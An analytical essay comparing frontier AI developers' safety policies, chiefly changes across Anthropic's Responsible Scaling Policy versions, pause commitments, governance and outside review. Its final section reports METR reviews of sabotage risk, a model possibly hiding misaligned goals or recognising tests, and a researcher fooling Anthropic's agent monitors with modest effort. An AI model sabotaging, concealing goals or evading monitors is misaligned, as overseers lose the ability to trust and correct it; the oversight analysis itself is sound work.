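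Google DeepMind would normally want security at RAND's level 2 before continuing, but it may also proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One example it gives is security that matches that of other models with similar abilities. If those models were poorly protected, Google DeepMind could meet this condition without improving its security. It introduces the whole set of conditions with "for example", so it could presumably justify proceeding on other grounds.

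Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found and applied adequate safeguards. In METR's excerpts, this promise has no exception for residual risk, so it is firmer on deployment than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, although Amazon still decides what is adequate. The promise doesn't cover development, so Amazon could keep the weights under the existing security and train a more capable model.

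METR's table shows this gap in Amazon's policy. It marks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having both halting elements. In this example, though, only Anthropic had to stop training comparable models. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind clearly had to stop anything if its decision-makers were satisfied with the risk.

The other commitments on the list vary just as much. G42 promises to pause further development if it can't reach the necessary level of security, which is close to what Anthropic promised. Microsoft would pause both development and deployment for a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia's wording is vaguer. METR added the company to the list for halting development in December, but the sentence it quotes refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without stating when that would be. METR defines the element as a commitment to halt, which this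 sentence doesn't clearly make.

The table also doesn't show changes in wording over time. According to METR's August 2024 edition, OpenAI allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached its evaluation thresholds too early, the company would either pause deployment or development, or add protocols to ensure that no model got further without adequate safeguards. Both companies had replaced these passages by December 2025, but METR still counted both as having the element.

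### What v3.0 did to the pause commitment

Anthropic had promised since v1.0 to pause training whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the first version committed Anthropic to pausing both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

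Anthropic dropped this general commitment in v3.0. What remains is a set of promises that depend on its competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
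- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

If one competitor is careless and close behind, neither promise applies.

Helping novices with biological weapons doesn't make a model "highly capable", so neither of these delays would apply to the hypothetical model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models like it, whatever its competitors do. But since v3.0, the policy hasn't required Anthropic to delete weights or pause training if it fails to do so. Instead, Anthropic must assess the remaining risk in its Risk Report and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

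This matters less for known weapons, because Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections in place. The bigger change concerns the next threshold, CBRN-4. In v2.2, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 and promised to define the safeguards before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. In v3.4, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models capable of helping with new weapons at roughly RAND's security level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It could therefore follow its plan and still fall well short of the security it thinks such a model needs.

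Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

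The argument has some force, since a pause does little good if a less careful company builds the same model a few months later. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which tends to be when competitors are close. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether the world is safer with it at the frontier, and it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

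In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Whether Anthropic broke a commitment is debatable, because it had always reserved the right to revise the RSP and says it has not yet faced the situation that prompted this revision. It is harder to rebut the criticism that the promise was worth less than it appeared, because Anthropic removed it before having to give anything up to keep it.

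METR's December 2025 entries are only partly accurate for the policy now in force. Those on weight security and deployment are still a fair guide to the protections Anthropic says it maintains, although v3.0 no longer contains the four security criteria or the seven deployment criteria. The entries on halting are out of date because they quote the deletion of weights and the training pause. If METR applied its definition to the newer text, it might well still mark both halting elements as present because of the delays that depend on competitors, since it accepted much less from Nvidia. The presence table would then show no change for Anthropic.

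## Governance, outside review and changes to the policy

METR's last two elements concern who checks that a company follows its policy and who can change the policy. METR found both in all twelve policies in December 2025, so its table of which elements each policy contains shows no difference between the companies here.

In August 2024, METR defined accountability as "exploratory intentions" to seek outside oversight, which was about as much as the three policies offered. From RSP v1.0, METR quoted only Anthropic's statement that external audits should support the safety measures of a developer working at ASL-4. ASL-4 was a level for future models, so Anthropic had no obligation under that sentence at the time. OpenAI went further, promising that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards by reproducing the findings or checking the methods, though OpenAI would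 decide how often. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was exploring whom to alert when a model reached a threshold and would explore how to involve outsiders.

METR's excerpt makes v1.0's governance look slightly weaker than it was, because METR was looking for outside oversight and left out internal arrangements such as the Responsible Scaling Officer. That post already existed under v1.0, since Anthropic lists an expansion of the officer's duties among the changes in v2.0. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic if only outside checks are counted.

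### What RSP v2.2 promised

By December 2025, METR's definition covered internal as well as external oversight, and METR quoted ten provisions from v2.2. Anthropic promised to:

- keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer;
- rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights and a severe jailbreak;
- give staff summaries of its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and show a smaller group nearly the full text;
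- ask internal teams for feedback on those reports;
- let staff report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously;
- prevent non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism of an employer, from stopping people raising safety concerns in public;
- publish summaries of the reports when it deploys a model, and periodically release information on internal reports of noncompliance;
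- consult outside experts when developing and running its assessments;
- notify a US government body if a model needs protections stronger than ASL-2;
- commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year.

The channel for reporting breaches has an obvious weakness: the person who receives the complaints is also responsible for carrying out the policy.

The annual review is the most distinctive item on the list, because no other company in METR's excerpts promises to have an outsider check whether it followed its own policy. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could establish that Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late, as happened in 2024, but wouldn't be asked whether the tests were good enough to detect a dangerous ability. A company could therefore pass the review even if its safeguards didn't work. The review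 would still be useful, because questions about procedure tend to have definite answers that Anthropic has little room to dispute.

### What the other companies promised

OpenAI's commitment to outside checks has weakened since 2024. It now works with independent testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of its safeguards, and its internal advisory group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion. METR counted OpenAI as having this element in both years. If OpenAI invites testers, they may find a dangerous ability that its own staff missed, whereas Anthropic's procedural reviewer wouldn't be looking for one. OpenAI is also fairly specific about what it will publish for major deployments: the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category of danger, and its reasons for deploying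 the model.

In Google DeepMind's short passage, the company "aim[s]" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help the development of safe AI. It may also consider telling other organisations. The passage METR quotes contains nothing about outside testing or complaints from staff. Under the heading on updates, however, METR quotes Google DeepMind's plan to assess its own adherence to its framework as part of a process it runs at least once a year. This compliance check is presumably internal, and someone who read only the accountability excerpts would miss it.

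At Microsoft, executives make the final decision on deployment, and the framework falls under the company's independent internal audit and board oversight. Staff can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board of four executives, including its general counsel, that investigates possible breaches and escalates serious ones to the company's leadership. G42 also promises a yearly external review of whether its framework is adequate, whereas Anthropic's reviewer considers whether the company followed its policy.

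xAI assigns "risk owners" who are responsible for mitigating particular risks. Most of the rest of its passage describes what it "may" do in an emergency, such as temporarily shutting a system down. It does say that employees have whistleblower protections if they take concerns about imminent threats to government agencies. In March 2025, METR had not found accountability in xAI's draft or in Nvidia's policy, but it credited both companies with the element in December.

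METR warns in a footnote that companies may cover parts of accountability, such as internal governance or preventing noncompliance, in separate policies. For example, OpenAI's excerpt refers to a "Raising Concerns Policy", and in March 2026 Anthropic posted a separate policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation. A short excerpt is therefore poor evidence that a company lacks a complaints channel or an internal audit. It is somewhat better evidence that a company lacks outside review of its frontier safety policy, because a general corporate policy is unlikely to provide for that. So Anthropic's promise of an outside compliance check probably set it apart in December 2025. Google DeepMind's short excerpt doesn't show that its internal governance was weak.

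Some of these provisions are no longer purely voluntary. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and forbids retaliation against those who use it. Developers must also describe their approach to outside assessment and, when they deploy a new frontier model, report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

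### Who can change a policy

Under v2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The table compares Anthropic with the other companies for which METR quotes an approval procedure or a review interval.

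| Company | Who reviews or approves changes | How often it reviews the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (v2.2) | The board, in consultation with the Trust | No interval given |
| OpenAI | Its usual decision-makers, advised by an internal group | At least yearly |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | At least yearly |
| Microsoft | Its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Every six months |
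| Amazon | Nobody named | At least yearly |
| G42 | Its Executive Leadership Committee | Yearly, by an outsider |
| Magic | The board, with advice from outside experts | No interval given |

Anthropic also had to publish each new version before it took effect and record the differences in a changelog. Microsoft publishes its changes only "where appropriate".

The missing review interval has mattered little in practice, because Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. An interval protects against a policy becoming outdated, but the greater concern with the RSP is how easily Anthropic can loosen it.

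In v1.0, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, but could envisage "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then act only in consultation with governments, and make its case publicly as far as possible. The passage METR quotes from v2.2 contains no such condition. When Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause in v3.0, it cited competitive pressure that it said had not yet arisen, a much less serious situation than the emergency it had described in 2023.

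Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for v2.2, v3.1, v3.2 and v3.3, but not for the largest revisions, v2.0 and v3.0. A markup of a complete rewrite might not be much use, and Anthropic did explain v3.0 in a separate post.

### Reporting and outside review since v3.0

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap alongside its Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic describes them as public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. GovAI considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

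Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after that, but they must also approve it if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. This is a sensible safeguard because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted by that argument.

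Anthropic says it will work towards regular, public outside review of these reports. As of v3.4, a review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the officer can each decide that the redactions are that extensive.

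Since v3.2, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Discussing the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested a review and says that in its place he would request one next time.

The rules for a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. They see almost everything, comment on the quality of the reasoning and evidence, and may publish anything except confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond, so Anthropic may deploy the models before the reviewers publish.

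Anthropic has also changed its rules for handling breaches. Staff can now report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports. The public may learn less, because Anthropic promised in v2.2 to release information periodically about internal reports of noncompliance, whereas in v3.4 it says it "may" give public notice of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The policy no longer includes the incident exercises or the notice to the US government.

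Anthropic's policy still includes the third-party procedural review, with almost the same wording. It is unclear whether one has taken place. Anthropic's public history of the RSP, as updated on May 26, 2026, reports the lapses Anthropic found in its own 2024 review but mentions no completed third-party review. Anthropic had made the promise by May 2025, when v2.2 took effect, so a first review was due around the time of that update. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, so it could have commissioned a review without announcing it. This is a flaw in the promise, because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept it.

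### METR's own reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed the substance of some of Anthropic's reports. In October 2025, it ran a pilot review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Two more reviews followed in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR's main objections to the argument were that Anthropic relied on artificial tests of the model's behaviour without analysing in depth whether the model could tell it was being tested, and that it offered little evidence of the limits of what the model could do autonomously. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

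The second review, from May, deals with automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have given the same answer.

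Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR writes in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. A purely procedural review could have missed all of this, since Anthropic did assess the model and publish its findings.

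The reviews also led to changes. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR carried out both 2026 reviews under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto their publication. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had blocked one. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May it made no redactions. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future, which would bring its reviews closer to the terms in v3.4.

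METR and Anthropic work together in other ways. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

METR is therefore not a detached observer of Anthropic, particularly because it helped originate these policies. Anyone can, however, check the quotations in *Common Elements* against the published policies. The 2026 reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but weaker evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous, because both times it agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk.
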